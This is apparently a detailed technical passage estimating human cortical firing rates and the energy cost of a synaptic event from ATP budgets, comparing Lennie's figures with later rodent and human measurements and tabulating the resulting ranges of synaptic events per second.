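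Repeating the calculation with these values gives almost the same answer and shows how much each of the two causes contributes. The energy left for spikes after the subtraction grows by a factor of about 3.7, while the ATP needed for pumping per spike falls from 2.2 × 10^9 to about 1.3 × 10^9 molecules. Most of the increase therefore comes from the additional energy left for spikes.

At 0.94 spikes per second, the cortex would have about 3 × 10^14 synaptic events per second. If it used all its ATP on spikes, the same assumptions would give about 2.6 spikes per second and 9 × 10^14 synaptic events per second. The rate of 2.6 is a better strict ceiling than 1.25, which was calculated from typical values for glucose use and the energy of a spike. It is also about 16 times Lennie's best estimate, so the factor of eight that AI Impacts gave does not cover errors in the other inputs. The summary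 allows for some of those errors and concludes that the estimate is unlikely to be too low by much more than a factor of ten.

### How many neurons can be active at once

An average of 0.16 spikes per second allows only a few neurons to fire quickly at once. Lennie took 10 spikes in 200 milliseconds, or 50 per second, as an example of a strong signal. Dividing 50 by 0.16 gives about 312, so 1 neuron in 312, or about 60 million in the whole cortex, can send such a signal at any moment if all the others are silent. Many neurons in sensory areas fire a little even when they have no obvious task, which reduces the number that can send strong signals.

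He then calculated how much energy higher average firing rates would need. Each additional spike per second, averaged over all cortical neurons, uses about 3.8 watts of ATP, nearly as much as the cortex's present total. In his figures, the cortex accounts for 44 percent of the brain's glucose use. If its neurons averaged 1.8 spikes per second, it would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. At 13 spikes per second it would use more than the whole body, and at 100 it would use about 79 times its normal amount. With the favourable assumptions, the cortex would pass the whole brain's normal consumption at 3.1 spikes per second instead of 1.8.

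Mental tasks barely raise the brain's total energy use, but they change where the energy goes. *Brains Are Expensive, but Cognition Is Often Cheap* (Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka, 2025) reports that single regions can increase their use by up to 50 percent, while others often use less at the same time. Lennie argued that the brain must therefore move energy to the areas that need it. In his view, this explains why the brain controls blood flow locally and needs attention to select among tasks.

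Lennie supported the argument with earlier theoretical work on what fraction of neurons should be active to represent information with the least energy. That work suggests a few percent if each spike uses as much energy as he estimated. But if 3 percent of the neurons in a working region fired at 50 spikes per second, the energy supply would allow only about a tenth of the cortex to work this way at once. The cortex could still perform several tasks at the same time if each used little of it.

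Lennie also checked the budget for a highly active region, the visual cortex, where glucose use rises by about 50 percent between darkness and a rich, flickering display. He calculated that this increase would support an average of 0.80 spikes per second if the neurons were silent in the dark, enough for 1 neuron in 63 to fire at 50 spikes per second. If they already averaged 3 spikes per second in the dark, as recordings from lightly anaesthetised monkeys suggested, the extra energy would support another 2 spikes per second, enough for 1 additional neuron in 25 to fire at 50. He thought 1 in 63 more likely, because electrodes tend to pick up the neurons that fire most.

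Both figures assume that 50 percent more glucose supplies 50 percent more ATP. That is doubtful, because cells can break down glucose without oxygen, which yields only 2 ATP molecules per glucose molecule instead of about 30. Herculano-Houzel cites a measured rise of 8 to 12 percent in ATP production when people view visual stimuli. That would let the average rate rise from 0.16 to about 0.3 spikes per second, equivalent to roughly 1 neuron in 160 to 190 firing at 50 spikes per second. On this evidence, even a busy visual cortex has fewer active neurons than Lennie thought.

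### Why the human rate should be lower than the rat's

Lennie calculated that a spike in the human cortex uses 3.3 times as much energy as one in the rat, and that maintaining a neuron's resting potential uses 2.6 times as much. Yet a gram of human cortex uses only about a third as much glucose as a gram of rat cortex. He concluded that a much smaller share of neurons must be active in humans. Herculano-Houzel's results fit this conclusion. She found that energy use per neuron is roughly constant across six species of rodents and primates, so neurons whose spikes use more energy have to fire less often.

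Lennie's comparison with rats has held up better than his estimate of the human rate. In *Evaluating the gray and white matter energy budgets of human brain function*, Yu, Herman and colleagues (2018) estimated about 1.2 spikes per second in the awake human cortex. This is more than seven times Lennie's figure, but still about a quarter of the rate in rats.

A shortage of energy may not be the only reason neurons in large brains fire rarely. Simões, Andrade and colleagues (2025), in *Allometric scaling of brain activity explained by avalanche criticality*, simulated networks in which one neuron's spike can set off a cascade of others. Their model had no energy limit, but the average neuron still fired less in larger networks. When a fifth of the neurons were inhibitory, the total number of spikes grew only as the number of neurons to the power 0.37. However, they gave networks of every size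 the same small external input, which probably accounts for part of the decline. If their explanation is right, neurons in large brains would fire rarely even with energy to spare, and the energy limit would still hold as an upper bound.

### Average rates and peak rates

The energy bound limits only the average firing rate over neurons and time, so a single neuron can fire much faster for a short period. *The cortical energy needed for conscious perception* describes cells in the auditory cortex that reach at least 150 spikes per second. A neuron that fires 100 times in one second uses as much energy for spikes as the average neuron does in more than ten minutes. The brain stores too little energy to supply this from reserves, so the blood has to keep delivering fuel to active areas, and other neurons have to fire less.

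High rates in recordings are therefore compatible with a low average, especially as the recorded neurons are not a random sample. The paper on conscious perception warns that recordings probably favour large cells that fire often and miss cells that rarely fire. *Optimizing BCPNN Learning Rule for Memory Access*, which describes a computer model of the cortex, uses an average of about 0.1 spikes per second for all neurons, taken from Lennie, and about 20 for the active neurons that experimenters record. At these rates, about 1 neuron in 200 would be active if the others were silent.

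The share of neurons that fire also depends on the length of time considered. At the average of one spike per second that Delbruck and Liu calculated, about 1 neuron in 1,000 fires in any given millisecond, according to *Exploiting neuro-inspired dynamic sparsity for energy-efficient intelligent perception*. At 0.16 spikes per second, it would be about 1 in 6,000.

A given total number of spikes produces the same number of synaptic events whether all neurons fire slowly or a few fire quickly, provided that the active ones have an average number of synapses. Sixty million neurons firing 50 times per second and 19 billion firing once every six seconds both produce about 3 × 10^9 spikes and about 5 × 10^13 synaptic events per second.

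## Setting the cost of one synaptic event

The rodent budget that Lennie scaled up shows how to convert a count of ions into joules per synaptic event. Later measurements lowered its estimate of the energy used by a spike, so older published energy figures are higher than newer ones.

### Counting ions in a rodent neuron

Attwell and Laughlin, in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, followed one spike through a typical neuron and added up the ATP for each stage. They started with the least sodium that can produce a spike's change in voltage, 2.88 × 10^8 ions according to BioNumbers' *The minimum Na+ influx to initiate the action potential and propagate it*, and multiplied it by four to allow for the overlap between the sodium and potassium currents. At three ions per ATP molecule, the spike needs:

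4 × 2.88 × 10^8 ÷ 3 = 3.84 × 10^8 ATP molecules

The synaptic estimate starts from the release of a single vesicle of glutamate. Lennie gives the charge that then enters the receiving cell as 6.7 × 10^-14 coulombs, or about 420,000 sodium ions, which take about 140,000 ATP molecules to pump out. Attwell and Laughlin's figure is 137,000 ATP molecules. BioNumbers' *The sum of energy expended per vesicle of glutamate released* puts the total at 164,000, and calcium entry, vesicle recycling and glutamate recycling account for most of the ATP not used to pump out sodium.

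The axon of an average rodent neuron has about 8,000 boutons, the swellings that release transmitter, according to BioNumbers' *Number of boutons (presynaptic terminals) in rodent cortex*. The budget assigns 3.28 × 10^8 ATP to the synaptic effects of one spike, enough for 2,000 vesicles. It therefore assumes a quarter of the boutons release one vesicle each when a spike arrives.

A spike and its synaptic effects together use 7.12 × 10^8 ATP. At 4 spikes per second, this comes to 2.85 × 10^9 ATP per neuron per second. BioNumbers' *ATP usage on signaling in rodents* gives a total of 3.29 × 10^9 once resting potentials are included. Only the per-spike figure is needed to calculate the energy per synaptic event. Dividing it by 8,000 boutons gives 89,000 ATP, or 7.4 × 10^-15 joules, per arrival. Dividing it by 2,000 vesicles gives 356,000 ATP, or 3.0 × 10^-14 joules, per successful transmission.

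### Why a mammalian spike uses less energy

The factor of four came from the squid giant axon. The neuroscientist Michael Häusser compared its overlapping currents to pressing the accelerator and the brake at the same time.

Alle, Roth and Geiger's *Energy-efficient action potentials in hippocampal mossy fibers* (2009) tested the factor on thin unmyelinated axons from the rat hippocampus. According to Akst's *Neurons don't waste energy*, the researchers recorded the shape of a spike as it travelled down the axon, then removed a small patch of membrane, put it through the same sequence of voltages and measured the currents. The sodium current had almost finished before the potassium current began, and total sodium entry was only 1.3 times the minimum.

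Alle cautioned that the study examined one kind of axon. Häusser, who took no part in it, added that it inferred ATP use from the currents rather than measuring it. Temperature probably explains part of the difference from the squid. *Temperature-fastened sodium inactivation accounts for energy efficient cortical action potentials* (Yu, 2012) found in simulations and experiments that sodium channels close faster in warmer tissue, which shortens the overlap.

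Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012), in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*, then revised the rodent budget. For the cortex, they replaced the factor of 4 with 1.24, which Carter and Bean had measured in cortical pyramidal neurons. This cuts the spike's energy by 69 percent, to 1.19 × 10^8 ATP. The synaptic effects still need 3.28 × 10^8 ATP, which is slightly less than the spike needed before the revision and almost three times what it needs after.

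The corrected total is about 4.5 × 10^8 ATP per spike, which comes to 4.6 × 10^-15 joules per arrival and 1.9 × 10^-14 joules per successful transmission. The factor ranges from 1.04 in a model of the cerebellum's tiny granule cells to 2 in its large Purkinje cells, but a factor of 2 in the cortex would raise the energy per event by only about 16 percent.

Measured energy use gives a rough check on these numbers. In the revised budget, signalling and resting potentials together use 20.4 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute, while rat cortex uses 33 to 50 in total. Even if the whole total went to spikes and their synaptic effects, each event could use at most two to three times the calculated energy. This limit assumes that the neurons average 4 spikes per second, and each event could use more if they fire less often.

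### From a spike to a synaptic event

All these budgets have the same form:

energy per arrival = A ÷ N + p × q

energy per successful transmission = A ÷ (N × p) + q

Here A is the energy needed to carry the spike through the neuron, N is the number of synapses it reaches, p is the release probability and q is the energy used as a result of one release. In the rodent budget, q is 164,000 ATP molecules, or 1.4 × 10^-14 joules. The second line is the first divided by p.

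Lennie's human figures convert in one step:

2.4 × 10^9 ATP ÷ 17,500 synapses ≈ 1.4 × 10^5 ATP ≈ 1.1 × 10^-14 joules per arrival

When half of all arrivals fail, each successful transmission uses twice as much energy, about 2.3 × 10^-14 joules. Replacing the squid factor with 1.24 reduces A from 9.2 × 10^8 to 2.9 × 10^8 ATP and the total for the whole spike to about 1.7 × 10^9 ATP.

| Budget | ATP per spike | Joules per arrival | Joules per successful transmission |
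|---|---|---|---|
| Rodent, 2001 | 7.1 × 10^8 | 7.4 × 10^-15 | 3.0 × 10^-14 |
| Rodent, 2012 correction | 4.5 × 10^8 | 4.6 × 10^-15 | 1.9 × 10^-14 |
| Human, Lennie | 2.4 × 10^9 | 1.1 × 10^-14 | 2.3 × 10^-14 |
| Human, with the 2012 factor | 1.7 × 10^9 | 8 × 10^-15 | 1.6 × 10^-14 |

### Release probability

Release probability changes the energy per arrival more than any other choice. With the corrected human values for A and N, and the rodent value for q, the formula gives:

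| Release probability | Joules per arrival | Joules per successful transmission |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 × 10^-15 | 2.7 × 10^-14 |
| 0.25 | 4.8 × 10^-15 | 1.9 × 10^-14 |
| 0.5 | 8.2 × 10^-15 | 1.6 × 10^-14 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 × 10^-14 | 1.5 × 10^-14 |
| 1 | 1.5 × 10^-14 | 1.5 × 10^-14 |

From the top row to the bottom row, the energy per arrival rises more than fivefold, while the energy per successful transmission falls by less than half. An estimate of successful transmissions is therefore more reliable than an estimate of arrivals, but it is less convenient because multiplying the number of synapses by the firing rate gives arrivals.

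Experiments support a wide range of release probabilities. Lennie considered his 50 percent failure rate conservative, because cortical synapses near body temperature fail less than 20 percent of the time when spikes are infrequent. For connections between large pyramidal neurons in layer 5, *Loose coupling between Ca2+ channels and release sensors* reports median probabilities of 0.50 in the prefrontal cortex and 0.66 in the somatosensory cortex. The researchers varied the calcium around the cells and worked out the probability from how the variance of the responses changed with their average size.

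Part of the disagreement arises because an electrode records the combined response of all the release sites between two neurons. There are often several, and the recording shows a failure only if none of them releases. Harris, Jolivet and Attwell (2012), in *Synaptic Energy Use and Supply*, predicted that the most efficient release probability is lower when a connection has more sites. BioNumbers' *Probability of release of vesicle at synapse* lists their figures: about 0.7 for one site, 0.25 to 0.4 for four and about 0.1 for ten. If the sites act independently, the whole connection fails 30 percent of the time with one site, 13 to 32 percent with four and 35 percent with ten. Synapses whose energy per arrival differs fourfold can therefore produce very similar recordings.

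A low release probability also wastes some of the spike's energy, because A is the same whether or not the terminal releases any transmitter. *High-Probability Neurotransmitter Release Sites Represent an Energy-Efficient Design* found that nerve terminals with a release probability of 0.33 per site released 0.13 glutamate molecules per ATP molecule, while those with a probability of 0.11 released 0.06. This comparison covers only the sending side. The advantage of a high release probability is smaller when the currents in the receiving cell are included, as in the table.

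In the formula, a failed arrival uses only its share of the axon's energy. This is a slight underestimate, since calcium enters the bouton even when no vesicle empties. The figure for vesicles may also be too low. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* notes that boutons become much worse at recovering vesicle membrane when researchers block ATP production, which suggests that recycling needs more energy than the budgets include. But everything in q apart from the receptor currents adds up to only 27,000 ATP, so doubling it would raise q by about 16 percent.

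### Synapses per neuron and the step from rat to human

Dividing a published energy per spike by a newer synapse count gives the wrong answer, because most of the energy per spike is itself proportional to the number of synapses. Only the A ÷ N term changes with the count.

*Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* (Karbowski, 2014) lists 3.1 × 10^8 synapses per cubic millimetre of human cortex, less than half of Lennie's 7 × 10^8. With Lennie's neuron density, that gives 7,750 synapses per neuron. Dividing the corrected 1.7 × 10^9 ATP by 7,750 would give 1.8 × 10^-14 joules per arrival. If the synaptic part of the budget instead scales with the number of synapses, the energy per arrival is 9.9 × 10^-15 joules with 7,750 synapses per neuron and 7.6 × 10^-15 joules with 30,000. A fourfold range in synapse counts therefore changes the energy per arrival by only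 about 30 percent, provided axon length stays the same.

The same reasoning applies to scaling from rats to humans. Lennie's human spike uses 3.3 times as much energy as the rodent spike, but the human axon is 2.5 times as long and reaches 2.2 times as many synapses, so dividing the energy among the synapses removes most of the difference. Most of the rest arises because Lennie doubled the release probability from 0.25 to 0.5. Had he kept 0.25, his human spike would have used only 2.3 times as much energy as the rodent spike, and his figure per arrival would have been about 94,000 ATP, close to the 89,000 of the rodent budget.

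Some synapses that anatomists count may release nothing. For the cerebellum, Howarth and colleagues assumed that 85 percent of the synapses from granule cells onto Purkinje cells fall silent after learning. If all of them were active, the cerebellar cortex would need 38 percent more signalling energy. Including silent synapses in N lowers the average p and therefore the average energy per arrival.

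### The axon's share, and average versus marginal energy

A calculation can leave out A and count only the energy used at the synapse, but then it has to budget for spikes separately, as Karlheinz Meier did. Otherwise it includes arrivals with no spike to cause them. Leaving out A would remove 38 percent of the energy per arrival in Lennie's original budget and 17 percent after the squid correction.

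Lennie left out the myelinated parts of axons that leave the cortex and re-enter it elsewhere. The omission probably has little effect on the energy per event. The review *Synapses* reports that white matter uses about a third as much energy as grey matter, and that most of white matter's energy goes to resting potentials and general upkeep.

All the figures above are marginal, meaning the extra energy for one more event. Attwell and Laughlin also expressed this energy as oxygen consumption, which rises by 145 millilitres per hour for each 100 grams of grey matter when every cortical neuron fires one more spike per second. An average figure divides all signalling energy, including that for resting potentials, by the number of events. At 4 spikes per second the two figures are similar. In the 2001 budget, the average is 103,000 ATP per arrival and the marginal figure is 89,000.

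At low firing rates, the energy per arrival is much higher when it includes a share of the resting energy. At Lennie's estimated rate for human cortex, a neuron fires 0.16 times per second and causes about 2,800 arrivals per second. Maintaining its resting potential and those of its support cells takes 1.15 × 10^9 ATP per second. Dividing this among the arrivals raises the energy of each to about 550,000 ATP, or 4.5 × 10^-14 joules, four times the marginal figure.

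The marginal figure is the right one for the energy bound, because the average depends on the firing rate, which is the unknown. The average also includes the energy for resting potentials, so subtracting that energy from the power and then dividing by the average counts it twice. The marginal energy of a spike seems fairly constant. Howarth and colleagues cite recordings in which the excess sodium changed very little at rates up to 300 spikes per second, though release probability can rise or fall when a neuron fires quickly.

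### What human synapses add

Lennie assumed that human synapses work like those of rats. Researchers can now test this assumption on living human tissue that surgeons remove while treating epilepsy or brain tumours.

Tore, Monni and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex*, report about 6 release sites in each human active zone, the patch of membrane where vesicles empty, compared with about 1.6 in rats. This finding matters most for energy because more sites can release more vesicles. If each site has a release probability of 0.25, an arrival in the human synapse releases 1.5 vesicles on average. Replacing p × q with 1.5 × q raises the energy per arrival to about 2.2 × 10^-14 joules. This figure may not apply to most of the cortex, because the count comes from synapses onto one type of inhibitory neuron. It may also be too high, because when several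 vesicles empty onto the same receptors, each may let in less sodium than a single vesicle would.

The evidence on reliability is mixed. *Ultrastructural membrane dynamics of mouse and human cortical synapses* cites a failure rate of 0 percent between human pyramidal neurons and 25 percent in mice. If these rates describe whole connections, as recordings from pairs of cells usually do, they don't show that every human synapse releases every time. *Layer V Neocortical neurons from individuals With drug-resistant epilepsy* tested reliability less directly by stimulating the tissue twice, 60 milliseconds apart. Synapses with a high release probability usually respond more weakly the second time because they have used up vesicles, but here the second response averaged 1.03 to 1.15 times the first. This does not fit easily with near-perfect reliability, although epilepsy may have altered the tissue.

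Human synapses also look larger. *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex* (Eichler, Kruse and colleagues, 2025) describes bigger dendritic spines, the small outgrowths that carry most excitatory synapses, and suggests that they hold more receptors. More receptors would let in more sodium per release and raise q. At a release probability of 0.5, q accounts for 83 percent of the energy per arrival, so doubling the current would nearly double the energy.

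Differences in the spike matter much less. *Human voltage-gated Na+ and K+ channel properties underlie sustained fast AP signaling* found that sodium channels in human pyramidal neurons shut down more slowly and less completely than in mice, so Tore and colleagues expect human spikes to use more energy. If the excess factor were 2 instead of 1.24, the energy per arrival would rise by about 10 percent. But Tore and colleagues also cite evidence that the membrane of human neurons in layers 2 and 3 has only half the usual capacitance. If that were also true of these neurons' axons, it would halve A and lower the energy per arrival by about 8 percent.

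### A range for the calculation

If each arrival releases at most one vesicle, the corrected energy per spike and release probabilities from 0.25 to 1 give 5 × 10^-15 to 1.5 × 10^-14 joules per arrival. The round figure of 10^-14 is towards the upper end of this range. A successful transmission uses 1.5 × 10^-14 to 3 × 10^-14 joules, and the upper value allows for release probabilities as low as 0.1. Ten watts would then support 7 × 10^14 to 2 × 10^15 arrivals per second, or 3 × 10^14 to 7 × 10^14 successful transmissions per second.

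The 10^-13 joules that Delbruck and Liu assumed is hard to reach with these ion counts, because every arrival would have to release about seven vesicles. A strict ceiling uses the lowest plausible energy, which is about 3 × 10^-15 joules per arrival at a release probability of 0.1. At 10 watts, that allows just over 3 × 10^15 arrivals per second. If human synapses release several vesicles at a time, the real number of events will be lower, but the ceiling will still hold.

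## Choosing how much of the brain's power to count

The brain uses 20 watts of glucose energy, of which its cells get about 10 watts as ATP. The energy per event comes from counting ATP molecules, so the power we divide by it has to be ATP power. Using the 20 watts instead doubles the answer.

How much of the ATP to count matters more. A strict ceiling counts all of it, while an energy-based estimate counts only the ATP used for spikes and synaptic transmission. Published figures for that share range from 13 to 80 percent, which changes the estimate by a factor of six.

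### From glucose to ATP

The conversion takes four steps:

1. A young adult brain uses 77 milligrams of glucose per minute, or 0.43 millimoles.
2. Burning a mole of glucose releases about 2,800 kilojoules, so this amount releases 20 joules per second, or 20 watts.
3. At 30 ATP molecules per molecule of glucose, the brain makes 12.8 millimoles of ATP per minute, or 1.3 × 10^20 molecules per second.
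4. At 8.3 × 10^-20 joules per molecule, this is 10.7 watts.

The safest method is to divide the number of ATP molecules used per second by the number used per arrival. If an arrival uses 100,000 molecules, close to the corrected human figure, the result is 1.3 × 10^20 ÷ 10^5, or 1.3 × 10^15 arrivals per second. Working in molecules instead of watts avoids having to assume a value for the energy in one ATP molecule, which varies with the concentrations of chemicals in the cell. *Reduced Gibbs free energy supply hinders brain information processing during mental fatigue* (2026) calculates that a molecule of ATP releases more energy in the brain and heart than in the liver.

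The number of ATP molecules made from each glucose molecule does not cancel out. The same paper states that the brain uses 25.6 moles of ATP a day. It assumes a 1.5-kilogram brain using 310 nanomoles of glucose per gram per minute, so each glucose molecule would have to yield 38 ATP molecules. That is the theoretical yield in older textbooks, which ignores losses inside the cell. At a yield of 30, the same brain would make about 20 moles a day, and its ATP power would be 11.7 watts instead of 14.8.

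Estimates of glucose use also differ. *Unsupervised sleep-like intra- and inter-layer plasticity categorizes and improves energy efficiency* cites an estimate of 17.0 watts from brain scans, which supplies about 9 watts of ATP at a yield of 30 ATP per glucose. These differences are small compared with the effect of counting glucose watts instead of ATP watts, which roughly doubles the power.

### The ceiling

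The strict ceiling from the previous section assumes 10 watts and about 36,000 ATP molecules per arrival. Using 10.7 watts instead raises it to 3.6 × 10^15 arrivals per second. The ceiling does not depend on how the brain uses its ATP, so the dispute over signalling does not affect it. The small rise in energy use during mental tasks hardly affects it either.

An earlier paper by Karbowski, *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012), makes it possible to calculate a ceiling on the firing rate without whole-brain totals. Karbowski divided the glucose use of cortical tissue by its synapse density. Both change a great deal as a brain develops, but he found that the energy per synapse stays almost the same within a given species and brain region. In the primate cortex, it is 160,000 to 280,000 ATP molecules per second.

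At 36,000 ATP per arrival, a synapse could receive at most four to eight spikes per second. At a more typical 100,000 ATP, the limit is about two. These limits are on the high side because Karbowski's figure is each synapse's share of all the energy the tissue uses, including the energy for resting potentials and general upkeep.

### What counts as signalling

Lennie's 13 percent covers spikes and their synaptic effects but leaves out resting potentials, which take another 38 percent of the cortex's energy in his budget. Adding them brings the total to about 51 percent, which may be why *Sensory Adaptation in the Whisker-Mediated Tactile System*, a review that cites Lennie, gives 52 percent as the share for neural signalling. The fourfold difference between 13 and 52 percent would then come from a difference in definition.

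A 2013 study by Fahmeed Hyder, Douglas Rothman and colleagues really does conflict with Lennie's 13 percent. Karbowski reports that the study found signalling uses about four times as much energy as everything else, or 80 percent of the total, in both rats and humans. He describes the remaining fifth as resting activity, so the 80 percent appears to leave out resting potentials, as Lennie's figure does.

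Evidence for the high figure comes partly from magnetic resonance spectroscopy. A volunteer receives glucose containing carbon-13, a heavy form of carbon. The scanner tracks how quickly the carbon-13 appears in glutamate and in glutamine, the substance into which astrocytes convert used glutamate before returning it to neurons. The speed of this cycle indicates how fast neurons are releasing glutamate. Researchers compare this release rate with glucose use at different levels of brain activity. They count the energy the brain would still use with no glutamate release as non-signalling, and the rest as signalling.

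This method measures how energy use changes with activity, so its figure for signalling includes the energy used by any other process that speeds up when neurons fire more. *The restless brain* gives a range of 60 to 80 percent for signalling driven by spikes, but advises caution about the basis for that range.

A budget for grey matter in the 2025 review by Jamadar and colleagues makes it possible to see where the disagreement lies:

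| Use of ATP | Lennie | Jamadar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Spikes and synaptic transmission | 13% | 70% |
| Resting potentials | 38% | 20% |
| Upkeep and everything else | 49% | 11% |

(The second column adds up to 101 because of rounding.) The 70 percent consists of 49 percent for synaptic transmission, 9 for spikes, 8 for calcium in the axon endings and 4 for recycling transmitter. This share varies little across the cortex. Highly connected regions use 72 percent of their energy for synaptic transmission and spikes, and other regions use 68 percent.

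The two budgets differ most over spikes and synaptic transmission, by 57 percentage points. The newer budget's lower figure for upkeep accounts for about two thirds of that gap, and its lower figure for resting potentials accounts for the rest. Neither is easy to measure in a working human brain. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka wrote in 2025 that it was still not entirely clear which aspects of brain activity use the most energy. They also cite evidence that the brain can partly adjust the energy it uses for resting potentials. When mice went hungry, neurons in their visual cortex fired as often as before, and the brain saved energy by keeping resting potentials less steady. Lennie's calculation subtracts a fixed amount for resting potentials, so it doesn't account for this adjustment.

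### What upkeep consists of

Engl, Jolivet and colleagues (2016), in *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain*, tried to measure upkeep directly. They started from experiments in living animals in which blocking the sodium-potassium pump reduced the brain's energy use to about 45 percent of normal. Many published budgets allow much less than this for non-signalling processes, and few experiments had tested what those processes use the energy for.

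The researchers cut slices 0.3 millimetres thick from the hippocampus of 10-day-old rats. They measured oxygen at the surface and at three depths, added a drug that stopped one process, and measured again. An equation for how oxygen spreads through tissue then gave the change in oxygen use. They found that these processes accounted for the following shares:

- 25 percent for turnover of actin, the protein filaments that give a cell its shape and constantly gain units at one end while losing them at the other
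- 22 percent for turnover of microtubules, another set of filaments that cells constantly rebuild
- 18 percent for making lipids and proteins, probably almost all of it for lipids, because blocking protein production alone had no measurable effect
- 50 percent for the sodium-potassium pump

The shares add up to 115 percent. Engl and colleagues attribute the excess to noise in the oxygen readings and to measuring the pump's share in a solution without calcium. The share for actin falls between two earlier estimates, which were less than 1 percent of the brain's energy (from a model) and half the energy used by cultured neurons.

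These percentages do not carry over directly to a working brain, because the slices were almost silent. Drugs that blocked spikes or synaptic transmission made no detectable difference to oxygen use, so nearly all of the pump's 50 percent went to maintaining resting potentials. The percentages are also shares of a smaller total, since the slices used 0.47 millimoles of oxygen per litre per minute and the awake human brain uses about 1.3. If silent human tissue used as much as the slices, it would account for 36 percent of the brain's energy and leave 64 percent for spikes and synapses. That is close to the 70 percent in Jamadar and colleagues' budget and far from Lennie's 13 percent.

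The comparison is fragile, however. In another study, slices from 21-day-old rats used 0.7 millimoles, which would leave only 46 percent for signalling. The younger rats' slices used only 8 percent of the roughly 6 millimoles that grey matter uses in awake adult rats. Engl and colleagues also point out that neurons are still growing at ten days and that actin turns over faster when neurons are silent. Both effects would make upkeep look larger in the slices than in an adult brain.

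Their experiment with the pump is more informative for the dispute. With calcium in the solution, blocking the pump lowered oxygen use by only 15 percent, too little to distinguish from no change. Without the pump, sodium builds up inside the cells, which causes calcium to build up too. The cells use energy to remove that calcium, which hides the energy saved by blocking the pump. Since a living brain always contains calcium, blocking the pump there may make its share of energy use look too small.

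Lennie took his 50 percent figure from experiments of this kind, and his result is very sensitive to it, so his 13 percent looks more like a low estimate than a central one.

### A human budget built from both ends

Yu and colleagues calculated the energy budget of the human brain in two ways. They measured how much glucose grey and white matter oxidise. They also added up the energy used by neurons and support cells, based on the cells' physical properties and on electrical recordings and anatomical data specific to each species. They then compared the totals with results from brain scans, radioactive tracers, carbon-13 spectroscopy and electrodes.

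In the awake, resting cortex, signalling used about 70 percent of the energy and non-signalling processes about 30 percent. Inhibitory neurons and support cells together used 15 to 20 percent, and excitatory neurons used the rest. Comparing the calculations with the spectroscopy gave the average rate of about 1.2 spikes per second mentioned earlier.

The implied number of synaptic events depends on the synapse count. With the 164 trillion synapses that *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* cites for the neocortex, 1.2 spikes per second produce 2 × 10^14 events per second. If the cortex has 4.75 watts of ATP, as in Lennie's budget, 70 percent of that is 3.3 watts, or 1.7 × 10^-14 joules per event. Lennie's higher synapse density gives about 3.3 × 10^14 synapses, 4 × 10^14 events per second and 8 × 10^-15 joules per event. The last figure matches the corrected human energy per arrival from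 the previous section.

The same inputs explain why Yu and colleagues' firing rate is so much higher than Lennie's. Dividing 3.3 watts by the energy of the corrected 1.7 × 10^9 ATP per spike, and then by Lennie's 19 billion neurons, gives 1.2 spikes per second. This calculation changes only two of Lennie's inputs, the share of energy for signalling and the energy of a spike. The result matches Yu and colleagues' rate, so the two budgets are compatible. But the match isn't independent evidence that neurons fire at this rate, because Yu and colleagues also inferred their rate from measurements of metabolism.

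With 4.75 watts, 8 × 10^-15 joules per arrival and Lennie's synapse count, the different shares give these results for the cortex:

| Share of cortical ATP for spikes and synapses | Watts | Events per second | Spikes per second per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% (Lennie) | 0.6 | 8 × 10^13 | 0.23 |
| 70% (Yu and colleagues) | 3.3 | 4 × 10^14 | 1.2 |
| 80% (Hyder and colleagues) | 3.8 | 5 × 10^14 | 1.4 |
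| 100% | 4.75 | 6 × 10^14 | 1.8 |

The bottom row shows that once signalling uses 70 percent or more of the cortex's energy, the remaining uncertainty about its share hardly matters. Even if every other process used no energy, the firing rate would rise by less than half. The row is not a strict ceiling, because it uses a typical energy per event.

White matter spends a much smaller share of its energy on signalling. Jamadar and colleagues give 18 percent for signalling, 58 percent for resting potentials and 24 percent for upkeep. *Quantitative imaging of energy expenditure in human brain* used phosphorus spectroscopy to measure ATP breakdown directly in living people and found it about three times as fast in grey matter as in white. If grey and white matter each make up half the brain, the average share for signalling is (3 × 70 + 18) ÷ 4, or 57 percent, which is about 6 of the brain's 10.7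 watts. This assumes that the grey matter of the cerebellum and other regions divides its energy as the cortex does, which is uncertain.

### Shares that already assume a firing rate

Some published shares of the brain's power come from adding up the energy of spikes at an assumed firing rate, so using them to estimate the firing rate is circular. The 2026 paper on sleep-like plasticity, which describes a computer model of a spiking network, quotes such a split for a cortex whose neurons average 4 spikes per second. Upkeep and resting potentials take 40 percent of the energy, spikes 16 percent and synaptic transmission 44 percent.

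Sixty percent of the paper's 3.09 watts of ATP for cortical grey matter is 1.85 watts. If the cortex's 16.3 billion neurons each fire 4 times per second, each spike can use only 2.8 × 10^-11 joules, or 3.4 × 10^8 ATP molecules. That is a fifth of the corrected human figure for energy per spike, and less than even a rat's spike uses. At the corrected human figure, 1.85 watts supports only 0.8 spikes per second per neuron. But at that rate, the budget that gave the 60 percent share would give a different share.

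The earlier calculation from the same 3.09 watts, using Lennie's pump share and resting potentials, left no energy for spikes. Depending on the share chosen, this supply allows either an ordinary firing rate or no firing.

### Computation and communication

Levy and Calvert classify energy use by its role in information processing. They treat each neuron as estimating something about its inputs and expressing the result in the time between successive spikes. Their computation category covers the energy needed to pump out the ions that excitatory inputs let in between spikes. Their communication category includes the energy used for spikes, vesicle recycling and the resting potentials of axons.

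The physicist Vijay Balasubramanian explained the distinction between communication and computation in a commentary that Vocal's *brain power* reproduces in part. The optic nerve communicates when it carries visual information to the brain unchanged, while a neuron in the visual cortex computes when it combines its inputs to signal that a horizontal bar is in view.

In the first version of their paper, in 2020, Levy and Calvert assigned 0.2 watts of ATP to computation in the cortex and over 20 times as much to communication. In their revision, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, they halved the figure for computation to 0.1 watts and put long-distance communication at 3.5 watts, 35 times as much. The published paper followed in 2021.

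The 2026 paper reports their supply figures for the cortex as 3.09 watts of ATP for grey matter and 1.85 for white matter, or 4.94 in total. Computation and communication together use 3.6 watts, leaving 27 percent of the total. Balasubramanian's commentary reports the same percentage for growing synapses, which includes assembling actin, making membrane and moving material inside cells. Engl and colleagues count much of this as upkeep. The 2026 paper proposes a similar category, within upkeep and resting potentials, for the energy that preserves synapses and the molecular traces of memory.

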